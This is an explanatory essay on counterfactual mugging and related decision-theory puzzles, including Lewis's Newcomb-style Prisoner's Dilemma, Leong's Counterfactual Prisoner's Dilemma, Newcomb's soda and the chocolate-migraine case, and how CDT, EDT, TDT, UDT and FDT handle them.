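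Emile presented the story as a misinterpretation of counterfactual mugging that had come up in a chat. Another user in the chat, Boxo, had pointed out that the story was a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a random player is forced to cooperate, and not much like the mugging.

Boxo's description fits your side of the story well, because the alien can't hurt you, so you are as safe as if it had already cooperated. The description fits the alien's side less well, because an alien that had cooperated would have given up an arm or its equivalent, and this one gives up nothing. The alien is closer to the winner of the coin-flip game, who has no move to make.

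Commenters under the post objected that the story involves no counterfactual decision. One said it would be a counterfactual mugging only if Omega also told you that the alien would have decided exactly as you do. With that addition, you and the alien are like the twins. If you are someone who would give up an arm, you would have survived had the coin gone the other way. But giving up your arm still saves the alien's life, and nobody in Nesov's problem has anything like that at stake.

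Another commenter replied that the story is equivalent to a Prisoner's Dilemma if you decide on your strategies in advance and calculate the payoffs over both results of the toss. To do the calculation, which the comment leaves out, let A be how bad it is to lose an arm and D how bad it is to die, and suppose these are the same for both of you.

- Both would give up an arm: −A/2 each
- Both would let the other die: −D/2 each
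- One would let the other die and the other would give up an arm: 0 for the first, −(A + D)/2 for the second

As long as dying is worse than losing an arm, these payoffs are ordered as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Under EDT, you should be willing to give up the arm if D(2p − 1) > A, where p is the probability that the alien would choose as you do. If death is ten times as bad as losing an arm, p has to exceed 0.55. Since you know nothing about the alien, you may have no reason to put p above one half. The commenter's reply therefore restores the dilemma without making the players similar enough to give a selfish player a reason to cooperate.

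Another commenter wondered why the story included Omega, since it doesn't simulate or predict anyone, and suggested calling it a random truthful jerk.

Another game in the thread does require Omega to predict. Omega tosses a coin and asks you to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against the version of you who would have seen the other side. Omega knows what that version would have chosen. The commenter who proposed the game thought you should obviously cooperate, and hoped it would help people see why they should pay in the mugging.

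This case is easier than the mugging, though, because your real payoff depends on what the other version of you would choose. If the two of you are alike, a follower of EDT still expects more from cooperating after seeing the coin. Someone in the thread first thought that timeless decision theory, an earlier theory of Yudkowsky's, would defect here for the same reason it refuses to pay Omega, which is that paying improves nothing in the real world. They withdrew this after another user replied that your decision also determines what the other version would choose, and therefore the prediction that your real payoff depends on. In the mugging, paying brings the loser no such benefit.

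### Two Newcomb problems side by side

The coin-flip game has features of both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem, and Lewis argued in 1979 that every Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. He changes the story so that each prisoner can take $1,000 from a transparent box. A prisoner who leaves the money gets nothing for doing so, but the partner gets $1,000,000 in an opaque box. Each prisoner's situation then has three features:

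1. I can take $1,000 or leave it.
2. I may also get $1,000,000, but nothing I do now affects whether I get it.
3. I get the $1,000,000 if and only if my partner leaves their $1,000.

Newcomb's problem has the first two features, but in place of the third, you get the million if and only if the predictor expects you to leave your thousand. Lewis removes this difference in steps. The prediction doesn't have to come before your choice, as long as your choice can't affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on some process that *could* be used to predict your choice. The best such process is to put a replica of you in the same situation and see what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom copy or a pattern of beads on an abacus, and it could be a poor one. The easiest replica to find is another person facing the same choice, such as your fellow prisoner.

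To work out how reliable the replica must be, Lewis averages your confidence that it will match you if you take the thousand and your confidence that it will match you if you leave it. EDT and CDT disagree when this average is above (1 + r)/2, where r is the smaller sum divided by the larger. With Newcomb's sums, the threshold is again 0.5005. Lewis would take the thousand however alike the prisoners were, and would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He claims that people who disagree with him about one problem should also disagree with him about the other.

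Before the flip, the coin-flip game fits Lewis's three conditions. You can save an expected $50 by refusing. You may also receive an expected $5,000, which your choice can't affect, and you receive it if and only if the other player would pay. The ratio r is 0.01, so the threshold is 0.505, as it was for the twins. After the flip, the loser can still save $100 but can no longer win a prize, so the second and third conditions no longer hold. Lewis's argument therefore connects the mugging to Newcomb's problem only when the choice is considered from before the flip.

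In an August 2026 paper, Neal objects to Lewis's argument. His example has two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, who have each arranged a $1 million payment to the other. At the last moment, each finds that she can pay herself $1,000 instead. Sue may be a fairly good simulation of Alice, but she is just as good a simulation of Mary or any other embezzler of the same type. Her choice therefore doesn't provide a prediction about Alice *individually*, and Neal thinks Newcomb's problem requires such a prediction.

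For Neal, the Prisoner's Dilemma is closer to what he calls an impersonal Newcomb problem. The predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. It fills every opaque box if most people would take one box, and leaves them all empty if most would take two. Suppose you know only that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, with equal probability, and that you are typical. If you take one box, the probability that the share is 80% rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so under EDT, you should take one box. But everyone's opaque box has the same contents, so people who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than people who take one. Neal concludes that you should take both, and that you should defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma for the same reason.

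We can check this argument by imagining the coin-flip game played in two towns of equal size. In one, 80% of people would pay after losing, and in the other, 20% would. Each person plays against someone from their own town.

| | Payers' average | Refusers' average |
|---|---|---|
| Town where 80% would pay | $3,950 | $4,000 |
| Town where 20% would pay | $950 | $1,000 |
| Both towns together | $3,350 | $1,600 |

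Payers do much better overall because most of them live in the generous town, but within each town they end up with $50 less than refusers. If you don't know which town you come from and see yourself as typical, then under EDT you use the figures in the bottom row and pay. Under CDT, you compare payers with refusers within each town and refuse. Neal discusses groups like these and sides with CDT, because you can't control which group you belong to. He suspects that any remaining discomfort about defecting is a moral feeling about the players' complete selfishness.

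Your choice is also weaker evidence about the other player's choice when you already know more about how similar people choose. Neal calculates that Alice should cooperate under EDT only if her knowledge of people like herself and Sue amounts to fewer than about 1,000 past cases, split evenly between cooperating and defecting. By the same formula, the limit for the coin-flip game is about 99 cases. Beyond that, your own decision barely changes your estimate of what the other player would do, so you should refuse under EDT as well as CDT.

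Neal's point about individual prediction is a good objection to treating any two strangers as replicas of each other, but it is weaker against exact twins. Your twin is a replica of you in particular, so your own choice would still be informative about your twin's, however many other people you had observed. Neal accepts taking one box when a predictor simulates your thoughts in full, because you couldn't tell whether you were the real participant or the simulated one. That reasoning doesn't carry over to selfish twins in the coin-flip game, because whichever twin you are, the $10,000 that your payment could bring about would go to the other one.

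## A version in which refusing loses whichever way the coin falls

If you refuse to pay Omega after seeing tails, you end up $100 richer than someone who pays. In December 2019, Chris Leong and another LessWrong writer, cousin_it, independently came up with a variant, the *Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, in which people who would always refuse end up $9,900 poorer than people who would always pay, whichever way the coin lands.

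According to GreaterWrong (2019), a mirror of the forum, Leong posted a question on 17 December asking why you should pay in counterfactual mugging. Leong went through many of the usual answers, found none that worked, and published the new game four days later.

### Two muggings on one coin

Omega, again a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin and tells you the result. Either way, it asks you for $100. It then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. In the LessWrong wiki's wording, the prediction is about what you would have done if Omega had told you the other result, so the two situations differ only in which result you hear.

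A commenter noticed a loophole. Omega might make its forecast by imagining a coin that suddenly moves in a physically impossible way. If you watched the toss closely, you could then recognize the imagined case, pay only there, and collect the full $10,000 in reality without paying. Leong responded by having Omega toss the coin out of your sight.

Call the version of you who hears "tails" the tails-self and the version who hears "heads" the heads-self.

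| | Heads-self would pay | Heads-self would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Tails-self would pay | $9,900 each | Tails-self −$100, heads-self $10,000 |
| Tails-self would refuse | Tails-self $10,000, heads-self −$100 | $0 each |

The payoffs are ordered as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, with $10,000 as the temptation, $9,900 as the reward, $0 as the punishment and −$100 as the sucker's payoff. Each self is $100 better off refusing, whatever the other would do. The figures are twice those in the two-person coin-flip game, where each player had only a one-half chance of having to choose.

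In an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, both prisoners serve their sentences. Here the coin lands only one way, so only one of the two selves ever exists and receives a payoff. The other self matters because Omega makes a forecast about it, as in the game against yourself from Emile's alien-abduction thread.

Let a be 1 if you would pay on tails and 0 if you would refuse, and let b be the same for heads. If the coin lands tails, you end up with 10,000b − 100a. If it lands heads, you end up with 10,000a − 100b. Before the flip, the average is

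4,950a + 4,950b.

Each term is the value of one ordinary counterfactual mugging. In one, Omega asks for money on tails and gives the prize on heads, and in the other the sides are reversed. Omega runs both on the same toss, so it always asks you for money in one and may give you the prize in the other. The game is therefore two muggings side by side, like the two Newcomb problems Lewis found in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

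Combining the two muggings removes the gamble. Someone who would pay in a single mugging ends up with either −$100 or $10,000, whereas someone who would pay in both gets $9,900 for certain. In the terms of *Two Types of Updatelessness*, the combined game is an all-upside case, unlike the original mugging.

Always paying beats never paying even if the coin is loaded, but it may not be the best policy, because the two muggings still have separate odds. If the coin lands heads only once in 200 tosses, the mugging that asks for money on tails is a bad bet, and you would do better to refuse on tails and pay on heads. This policy is worth $9,949.50 on average, because you nearly always collect $10,000 without paying and otherwise lose $100.

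### The principle behind refusing

People who refuse Omega in the original mugging can admit that their unwillingness to pay would have cost them $10,000 if the coin had landed heads. They think this is irrelevant because they know it landed tails. Leong pointed out that repeating what would have happened on heads doesn't answer this objection.

In the comments under the new game, Leong stated the principle behind the objection, which is that any fact you know before you choose must be true in every alternative you consider. If you know that the coin landed tails, you may compare paying on tails with refusing on tails, but you may not count anything that happens on heads.

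Suppose you follow this principle in the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma and treat the other self's choice as settled. On tails, you refuse because paying would cost you $100 without changing what your heads-self would do. On heads, you refuse for the same reason. Omega foresees both refusals and gives you nothing. Someone who would pay on both sides gets $9,900 however the coin lands, so you can't attribute your loss to bad luck, as you could after losing a single mugging.

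Cousin_it tried but could not think of an opposite case, in which an agent that ignores its other possible selves is certain to get more than one that cares about them. This is because a policy that does better on both sides of the coin also has a higher average before the flip, so an updateless agent would already prefer it. But this holds only if the payoffs depend on what you would do, not on how you decide. If Omega gave $10,000 to everyone who updates, whatever they chose, updateless agents would be certain to do worse.

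One commenter suggested that you could get more than $9,900 by refusing once you know the coin has landed tails, while still being someone who would have paid on heads. Omega would recognize this and give you $10,000. Leong replied that you can commit to this policy in advance, but it works only half the time, because if the coin lands heads, you pay $100 and get nothing. And if you refuse only because you have seen how the coin landed, you would also refuse on heads, which leaves you with $0.

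Leong concluded that we should evaluate policies instead of individual acts. Someone could evaluate acts and make an exception for cases that resemble a Prisoner's Dilemma, but Leong considered that exception unprincipled. Leong also argued that anyone who evaluates policies and has a reasonable attitude to risk should pay in the original mugging too.

### Paying here and refusing in the original mugging

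A commenter under Leong's post disagreed with that last step. They would pay in the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma because their choice there is closely tied to the choice Omega predicts, and the prediction determines whether they *actually* receive $10,000. In the original mugging, paying brings nothing in the actual world, so they saw no inconsistency in paying in one case and refusing in the other.

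The commenter compared the new game to a twin Prisoner's Dilemma in which one twin's room has green walls and the other's has blue walls. The twins can tell their situations apart, but the colour gives neither of them a reason to choose differently. The same is true of heads and tails. If you pay, you can expect that you would also have paid if the coin had landed the other way, so you can expect the prize. This gives you a reason to pay even if you don't care about your other self.

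We can check this by calculating the expected values under EDT after the coin lands tails. Let p be the probability that the heads-self would choose as you do.

- Pay: p × $10,000 − $100
- Refuse: (1 − p) × $10,000

Paying is better if p, the probability that your two selves would choose alike, is above 0.505. At 0.9, paying is worth $8,900 and refusing $1,000. If you are certain that they would choose alike, the figures are $9,900 and $0. In the original mugging, paying after tails is worth −$100 and refusing $0, whatever p is. So a follower of EDT who updates on tails and never considers a world in which the coin landed heads can still collect $9,900 in the new game, while refusing to pay in the original.

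This is consistent with the principle that known facts must stay fixed. You know how the coin landed, but you don't know what Omega predicted, so the prediction can still vary with your act. You are certain to lose only if you also treat the other self's choice as independent of yours. A follower of CDT does this and gets nothing.

Leong conceded early in the exchange that paying in the new game doesn't commit you to paying in the original. But Leong still saw the new game as a counterexample to the principle, and thought that refuting the principle would remove the strongest objection to paying in the original. Later, Leong acknowledged that the principle leads to the loss only if you also assume independence.

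Leong gave an argument for that assumption. To compare paying with refusing, you have to set aside some of what you know about yourself. If you took into account that you always maximize utility, only one act might remain possible, and you would have nothing to compare it with. Leong therefore preferred to set aside everything you know about how you decide, which makes it possible that one self would pay and the other would refuse.

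However, the comparison doesn't require that much ignorance. You only have to be unsure *which* act you will choose, and you can be unsure of that while knowing that both selves would choose the same one. Leong eventually agreed that an agent could well be in this position, and that paying would then get it the $10,000.

Leong then suggested making the game less symmetric by having Omega ask for $200 on tails but still $100 on heads. Someone who would pay $100 wouldn't necessarily pay $200, so you could no longer infer from your consistency that both selves would do the same. Leong suspected that you would then have to think about whole strategies.

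But this change makes little difference. Paying on tails is now worthwhile if the probability that the two selves would choose alike exceeds 0.51 instead of 0.505, and most people who would pay $100 for a $10,000 prize would also pay $200. A larger gap between the two amounts could break the link between the two selves' choices. Suppose Omega asks for $9,000 on tails and $1 on heads. If you are 90% confident that your other self would do as you do, then under EDT you refuse on tails and pay on heads. You then gain $10,000 if the coin lands tails and lose $1 if it lands heads. That is better on tails but worse on heads than if you had been willing to pay on both sides, which would have given you $1,000 on tails and $9,999 on heads.

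This is a general difficulty with using the game against people who update. They lose on both sides of the coin only if both of their selves refuse. If only one self refuses, that self gets the best payoff in the table. If the selves reliably choose alike, a person who updates can treat this as a reason to pay. The game is therefore a good argument against someone who updates and also treats the other self's choice as fixed. Such a person could avoid the loss either by choosing policies or by giving weight to the link between the two choices, but only choosing policies would give them a reason to pay in the original mugging.

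### The refined version

Leong later thought that the game had been less helpful in explaining the point than hoped, and changed it in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*. Omega now asks for only $1, and threatens damage instead of offering a prize. The order of events is:

1. Omega tosses a coin.
2. It predicts what you would choose if the coin had landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope.
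3. It tells you the rules and how the coin landed.
4. It asks you for $1, and you pay or refuse.
5. It opens the envelope. If the prediction was that you would refuse, Omega does $1 million worth of damage to you.

You lose $1 if you would pay on both sides of the coin, and $1 million if you would refuse on both. If only one of your selves would refuse, that self loses nothing and the other loses $1,000,001. The game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but each self now saves only $1 by refusing and costs the other $1 million.

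| | Original mugging | Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma | Refined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega asks for | $100, on tails only | $100, on either side | $1, on either side |
| Result if you would always pay | −$100 on tails, $10,000 on heads | $9,900 | −$1 |
| Result if you would always refuse | $0 | $0 | −$1,000,000 |
| Under EDT, pay after seeing the coin if p exceeds | No value is high enough | 0.505 | 0.5000005 |

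Leong also restated the target. The revision was a response to Ihor Kendiukhov's post *On The Independence Axiom*, which is about a standard axiom of expected utility theory. According to the axiom, your preference between two gambles shouldn't change if you mix the same third possibility into both. Kendiukhov discusses a 1988 result by Peter Hammond, who derived the axiom from two assumptions. One is that you carry out your earlier plans. The other is *consequentialism*, which in decision theory, unlike in ethics, means that your choice at any point depends only on what is still possible from there. Kendiukhov argues that you can give up consequentialism without becoming exploitable, provided you stick to your plans.

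Leong wanted to "explode" consequentialism by showing the harm it can lead to. Leong argued that if you don't care about worlds where the coin landed differently, you would refuse to give up $1 even though this ruins your other self. Your other self would do the same to you, so you would be ruined whichever way the coin landed.

One commenter said they would refuse and thought nobody would be punished, because their punishment depended on another self who doesn't exist. Another commenter explained why this is mistaken. The other self is hypothetical, but Omega's prediction about it is real and already written down. The way you decide causes both that prediction and your actual decision, so someone who says they would refuse on either side should expect the envelope to contain a prediction of refusal.

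The sealed envelope helps show why the threat is real, but the explanation relies on the same link between prediction and decision that Leong's earlier critic used to justify paying. When Omega asks for the dollar, the envelope is still closed and the damage is still possible, so a consequentialist in Kendiukhov's sense can take it into account. They would pay under EDT, even though they care only about what can still happen to them, but refuse under CDT because paying can't change what is in the envelope. A commenter similarly doubted that the game refutes consequentialism but accepted that it shows how someone could design a scenario to exploit CDT.

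The new stakes don't help Leong against the earlier objection either. In the refined version, a follower of EDT pays even if your two selves are only very slightly more likely to agree than to differ, so it is easier to pay without caring about your other self. The new stakes do, however, remove most of the difficulty with loaded coins, since paying on both sides is now the best policy unless one side's chance is below about one in a million.

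The refined version replaces the prize with a threat, which may change some people's answer. A commenter attributed to Yudkowsky the view that you should accept bribes but not give in to extortion, because giving in encourages people to threaten you. Someone who agrees might pay in the earlier version but refuse in the refined one. Leong responded by assuming that nobody will ever find out, that you can't deter Omega, and that Omega will never do this again. These assumptions, which the earlier version didn't need, remove the usual reason for resisting threats.

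Another commenter asked why the refined version should persuade someone who already accepted losing in scenarios with Omega. For a follower of CDT, it vividly illustrates a loss they already face in Newcomb's problem. A follower of EDT can pay the $1 to avoid the damage and still refuse Omega's request for $100 in the original mugging.

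## The Chocolate Dilemma and other choices about chocolate

There appears to be no published problem called the "Chocolate Dilemma", but decision theorists have written about two choices involving chocolate: Newcomb's soda, and the case of a chocolate lover who gets migraines. In both, as in Newcomb's problem, your choice is evidence about something already settled. But nobody predicts your choice in these two cases, and this changes which policy is best.

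### Newcomb's soda

Yudkowsky described Newcomb's soda in a 2010 paper, *Timeless Decision Theory*, which is separate from his 2009 post about problems he couldn't yet solve. You are a subject in a clinical test, and the order of events is:

1. An algorithm picks one of two sodas for you at random, with equal chances. You don't know which one you are drinking.
2. The Chocolate Soda gives you a strong desire for chocolate ice cream, and the Vanilla Soda gives you one for vanilla. The desire is subconscious, so you can't detect it by introspection.
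3. You choose a chocolate or a vanilla ice cream. Eating vanilla earns you $1,000.
4. After the study, everyone who drank the Chocolate Soda receives $1,000,000.

Among the earlier subjects, 90% of those who chose chocolate ice cream had drunk the Chocolate Soda, and 90% of those who chose vanilla had drunk the Vanilla Soda.

| | You drank the Chocolate Soda | You drank the Vanilla Soda |
|---|---|---|
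| You eat chocolate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You eat vanilla | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with chocolate ice cream in place of taking one box. Under EDT, chocolate is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 and vanilla is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000, so you eat chocolate. Under CDT, you eat vanilla, because it adds $1,000 whichever soda you drank.

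Newcomb's problem and the soda problem differ if you can commit to a choice in advance. Before you drink, you have an even chance of getting either soda, whatever you have committed to eat, so committing to vanilla is worth $501,000 and committing to chocolate is worth $500,000. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 90% of the time, committing to one box is worth $900,000 and committing to both is worth $101,000. Followers of both EDT and CDT would therefore commit to one box and to vanilla. But if they could break these commitments when the time came to choose, followers of CDT would take both boxes and followers of EDT would eat chocolate.

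Yudkowsky considers both changes of mind a fault, because the payoff for an act is the same no matter when you decide on it. A follower of EDT could object that eating vanilla is worse news after the soda than before it. Yudkowsky replies that a follower of CDT has a similar excuse in Newcomb's problem, where taking one box has different effects before and after the forecast. He thinks it would be unfair to accept one excuse and reject the other.

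The change of mind can also cost money. Before the soda, a follower of EDT would pay $500 for a binding commitment to vanilla, since it raises their expected payoff by $1,000. After the soda, chocolate looks $799,000 better, so they would pay another $500 to get out of the commitment. They end up eating chocolate, as they would have anyway, but are $1,000 poorer.

Yudkowsky tried both problems on four friends who had never heard of Newcomb's problem. Three took one box and one took both. All four chose vanilla, although one of the three said chocolate at first. Four people are too few to show what most people would do, but their answers count against one explanation of why people take one box, Nozick's 1993 suggestion that people give some weight to EDT's figures and some to CDT's. In both problems, EDT's figures differ by $799,000 and CDT's by $1,000, so anyone who gives EDT's figures a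 weight of more than 0.125% should take one box and also eat chocolate. The three friends who took one box chose vanilla instead, which matches the commitments that would have been best in advance.

### The case for chocolate ice cream

The argument for eating chocolate is most intuitive if the 90% becomes 99.9999%. Out of a million people who eat chocolate, 999,999 then become millionaires. Out of a million who eat vanilla, only one does, and nearly all the rest get $1,000. At 100%, no one who eats vanilla gets the million. Someone who would eat chocolate at 100% seems to need a reason to switch to vanilla when the figure is slightly lower. Under EDT, chocolate remains the better choice until the figure falls to 50.05%, the same break-even point as in Newcomb's problem.

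This argument assumes that the record of earlier subjects applies to you. It might not if they knew nothing about the sodas and ate what they felt like eating. You know how the sodas work and are choosing by calculation, so their choices may be weak evidence about yours. A defender of chocolate can answer that the earlier subjects knew everything you know, and that the 90% held among them anyway.

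But the correlation between soda and ice cream can't hold among people who all reason to the same answer. Suppose 1,000 followers of EDT take part in the study, and the algorithm gives each soda to about 500 of them. If they all eat chocolate, about half have drunk the Vanilla Soda, and their average payoff is about $500,000. If they all eat vanilla, it is about $501,000. By contrast, 1,000 people who take one box in Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that is right 90% of the time, average about $900,000. A follower of EDT who knows that everyone like them eats the same ice cream should put the chance of having drunk the Chocolate Soda at one half, and therefore eat vanilla.

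For the 90% to hold, the soda has to change what some people choose. Suppose 80% of subjects always eat the flavour their soda makes them want, while the other 20% choose for their own reasons and split evenly. Half of that 20% match their soda by chance, which brings the total to 90%. If you are one of the 80%, your reasoning makes no difference to what you eat. If you are one of the 20%, your choice is no evidence about your soda, and eating vanilla gets you an extra $1,000. At 100%, nobody chooses independently of the soda, so a person who drank the Chocolate Soda couldn't carry out a plan to eat vanilla. The 100% version therefore doesn't show that the plan is bad.

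Defenders of chocolate can also answer the objection that EDT's recommendation changes after the soda. If the earlier subjects had bound themselves before drinking and the 90% figure had still held, a commitment to vanilla would be bad news in advance too, so EDT would recommend chocolate both before and after the soda. However, the soda works by changing what people want after they drink it, and a binding commitment stops that desire from affecting what they eat. If sodas and commitments still matched, the supposedly random algorithm would have to be choosing sodas based on people's commitments. The million would then depend on what you had decided, which would make the study a case of Newcomb's problem.

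### Chocolate and migraine

The philosopher Huw Price gave the other example in *Agency and probabilistic causality* (1991). People who get migraines often find that an attack follows a bar of chocolate, so they blame the chocolate. In Price's story, doctors discover that the chocolate is harmless. A bodily state that precedes the migraine causes first a desire for chocolate and later the attack. This seems to be good news for a chocolate lover with migraines, who no longer has any reason to abstain.

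It is uncertain whether the story is true of real migraines. Teaching slides from Neurotorium list three possibilities when an attack follows chocolate: the chocolate triggered it, the craving was an early symptom, or the two were unrelated. The slides describe telling these apart as a complex methodological problem. If chocolate triggers attacks, CDT can also recommend avoiding it, so the example works only if we assume Price's discovery.

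*Egan and Agents*, a paper that proposes a change to EDT, calls the chocolate lover Coco. Suppose that Coco values the chocolate at 1 and a migraine at −10, and that the bodily state always leads to a migraine.

| | Coco is in the state | Coco is not in the state |
|---|---|---|
| Coco eats chocolate | −9 | 1 |
| Coco abstains | −10 | 0 |

Eating is better by 1 in both columns, so CDT recommends it. Suppose Coco is in the state on 80% of the occasions when he eats chocolate and 10% of those when he doesn't. If he uses these figures under EDT, eating is worth 1 − 8 = −7 and abstaining is worth −1, so he abstains. Most people find this absurd, since going without chocolate doesn't prevent the attack. Lewis called this kind of reasoning "managing the news".

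EDT may still allow Coco to eat chocolate, because he can notice that he is craving it. Suppose he is in the state one day in five, and feels the craving on 90% of those days and on 10% of other days. Once he feels it, the probability that he is in the state is 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69%. If the state affects his eating only through the craving, the probability stays at 69% whether he eats or not, so EDT allows him to have the chocolate. Philosophers call this argument the *tickle defence*. It doesn't apply to Newcomb's soda, where the desire is subconscious. Yudkowsky notes that its supporters believe it also makes EDT recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

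Price used the migraine case in a defence of EDT. According to *Egan and Agents*, he questioned whether Coco, while still deciding, can treat abstaining as evidence that he isn't in the state. If Coco can't, EDT gives him no reason to abstain.

*Egan and Agents* accepts that Coco has this evidence but argues that he shouldn't use it to compare his options. Eating or abstaining doesn't change whether Coco is in the state, yet EDT prefers abstaining only because it treats the state as less likely if he abstains. Coco therefore knows that the comparison relies on a difference that doesn't exist. The paper proposes using the same probability for both options when deciding, such as the average of the two probabilities. With the average of 45%, eating is worth −3.5 and abstaining −4.5.

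The remedy gives the intuitive answer for Coco and recommends vanilla in Newcomb's soda. But using the same probabilities for both choices also makes taking both boxes $1,000 better than taking one, because the contents of the opaque box are as fixed as Coco's bodily state. Anyone who eats vanilla but takes one box, as Yudkowsky's friends did, needs a reason to treat a forecast differently from a soda.

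### How a forecast differs from a soda

In all these cases, an earlier cause links your choice to what you receive. The difference lies in where your policy comes in.

```
Newcomb's soda
  soda ---------> the ice cream you choose
    |-----------> $1,000,000 or nothing

Chocolate and migraine
  bodily state -> craving -> eating chocolate
    |-----------> migraine

Counterfactual mugging
  your policy --> paying or refusing on tails
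    |-----------> Omega's forecast -> prize on heads
```

The soda influences your choice, but adopting a different policy beforehand wouldn't change which soda you get. Let v be 1 for a policy of eating vanilla and 0 for a policy of eating chocolate. Before the soda, your policy is worth

500,000 + 1,000v.

The million contributes $500,000 whatever v is, so only the $1,000 affects the choice, and vanilla is the better policy. In the mugging, a policy of paying is worth 5,000a − 50a, and a appears in the prize term because Omega's forecast depends on your policy. The LessWrong wiki's *Counterfactual Mugging* similarly explains that an agent using updateless decision theory pays because its decision can influence both the heads branch and the tails branch.

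The mugging itself can be changed to work like the soda. Suppose Omega makes no forecast. Before the toss, it gives you one of two pills at random, and one of them makes people more willing to hand over money. On tails, Omega asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000 if you took the generosity pill. If you fix your policy before taking a pill, you have an even chance of getting the generosity pill whatever you decide:

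- Pay if asked: 0.5 × 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $2,450
- Refuse if asked: 0.5 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $2,500

Refusing is now the better policy by $50. The figures are the same as for a mugging by a predictor that guesses at random, because in both cases the prize does not depend on your policy.

The pill version also shows that valuing a choice from before the flip isn't always enough. Suppose 90% of people who would pay have taken the generosity pill, and 90% of those who would refuse have taken the other one. A follower of EDT who has swallowed an unknown pill, but hasn't yet seen the coin, values paying at $4,450 and refusing at $500. These values are the same as for a predictor that is right 90% of the time, but here they are misleading. Finding the policy that does best on average requires valuing each policy from before both the pill and the flip.

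| | Newcomb's soda | Chocolate and migraine | Newcomb's problem | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What you receive depends on | Which soda you drank | Your bodily state | A forecast of your choice | A forecast of your choice on tails |
| Best policy beforehand | Eat vanilla | Eat chocolate | Take one box | Pay |
| EDT when you choose, using the stated correlations | Eat chocolate | Abstain | Take one box | Refuse |
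| CDT when you choose | Eat vanilla | Eat chocolate | Take both boxes | Refuse |

EDT departs from the best policy in both the soda case and the mugging, but for different reasons. In the soda case it gives weight to a correlation that no policy could have exploited, and in the mugging it ignores the prize because the coin has already landed tails. Someone can therefore reject EDT's recommendation about ice cream and still pay Omega. Coco's example doesn't give anyone a reason to refuse either, since a policy of abstaining wouldn't have prevented any of his migraines, while a policy of paying would have earned $10,000 if the coin had landed heads.

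Sodas and perfect predictors are easy to tell apart, but some cases lie between them, such as a predictor that works only from your DNA. If it looks for a gene that inclines people to take one box, it resembles the soda, because you would have the gene whatever policy your reasoning led you to. If it could use the DNA to work out how you would reason about the boxes, it would be much closer to Omega. Functional decision theory needs a way to tell these cases apart, because its advice is based on what depends on the output of your decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares admitted that they had no general method for working this out, and called it perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, jessicata (2026) argues that the problem isn't well posed, and that nobody can adequately formalize the theory as a result.

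## What each decision theory says once you know the coin landed tails

When Omega asks for the $100, you can ignore what would have happened on heads, because you know the coin landed tails, or you can still give that outcome the weight it had before the toss. Decision theories disagree about the mugging mostly because they make this choice differently.

| Theory | Weight on heads | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Result |
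|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0 | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |
| EDT | 0 | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |
| Timeless decision theory, usual reading | 0 | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |
| UDT | 1/2 | $4,950 | $0 | Pay |
| FDT, choosing a policy | 1/2 | $4,950 | $0 | Pay |
| FDT, choosing an act | 1/2, or 0 if you update first | $4,950 or −$100 | $0 | Pay, or refuse if you update first |

### CDT and EDT

Followers of CDT and EDT update on what they observe and then compare acts. If o is the observation, they maximize these quantities:

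- CDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | o) u(a, s)
- EDT: V(a) = Σ P(s | a, o) u(a, s)

Once you have seen tails, every state in which the coin landed heads has probability 0. The only payoffs left in either sum are −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing, so refusing is the better choice under both theories. A bigger prize or a more accurate predictor makes no difference. Paying a price c is worth −c, so you refuse whenever c is above zero.

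If you follow EDT, you therefore refuse to pay, even though you would take one box in Newcomb's problem. Paying is still good evidence that Omega would have expected you to pay, but after tails you gain nothing from that expectation.

Someone who follows CDT can foresee refusing to pay and may want to prevent it. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that follows CDT and can rewrite its own decision procedure. If the program expects to face Newcomb-like problems, CDT recommends that it stop using CDT and instead always act in the way it would have wanted to commit to at the time of the rewrite. This works only for problems that begin after the rewrite, so in the mugging the program would pay only if it rewrote itself before Omega first studied it.

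### Timeless decision theory

In Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT), you draw a graph of what depends on what, including the mathematical computation that produces your decision. The LessWrong post *Decision theory* explains that this computation gives rise both to your decision and to what accurate predictors believe. You evaluate an option by setting the computation's result to that option and working out what follows. In Newcomb's problem, setting the result to "one box" also changes the predictor's forecast, so you take one box.

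In the graph for the mugging, the computation similarly determines both whether you pay on tails and what Omega would forecast on heads. But on the usual reading of TDT, you also update the graph on the fact that the coin landed tails. The prize then has probability 0 whatever the computation's result, so you refuse to pay.

Not everyone accepts this reading. In the forum discussion *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?*, one participant replied that TDT is underspecified, and that Nesov thought you could set it up by hand so that it pays, but others doubted this. Another quoted Nesov's tentative suggestion that TDT could "regenerate" the alternative in which the coin landed heads and Omega is deciding whether to give you the prize. You would add that alternative to the graph and make Omega's decision there depend on your computation.

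Critics replied that an agent who cares only about the real world has no reason to include a branch that didn't happen. If you include it because the agent cares about the people in it, you have changed the agent's goals without changing its decision theory. Someone who had argued that a suitable graph could make a TDT agent pay also conceded that TDT doesn't naturally lead to paying.

A participant in the discussion offered a different argument for paying. If a TDT agent pays, its past self had an expected gain of $4,950 and its present self loses $100. If it refuses, both get $0. The participant thought it would be strange for the passing of time to stop a *timeless* agent from winning. This argument is about what the theory ought to achieve, and it doesn't change the calculation.

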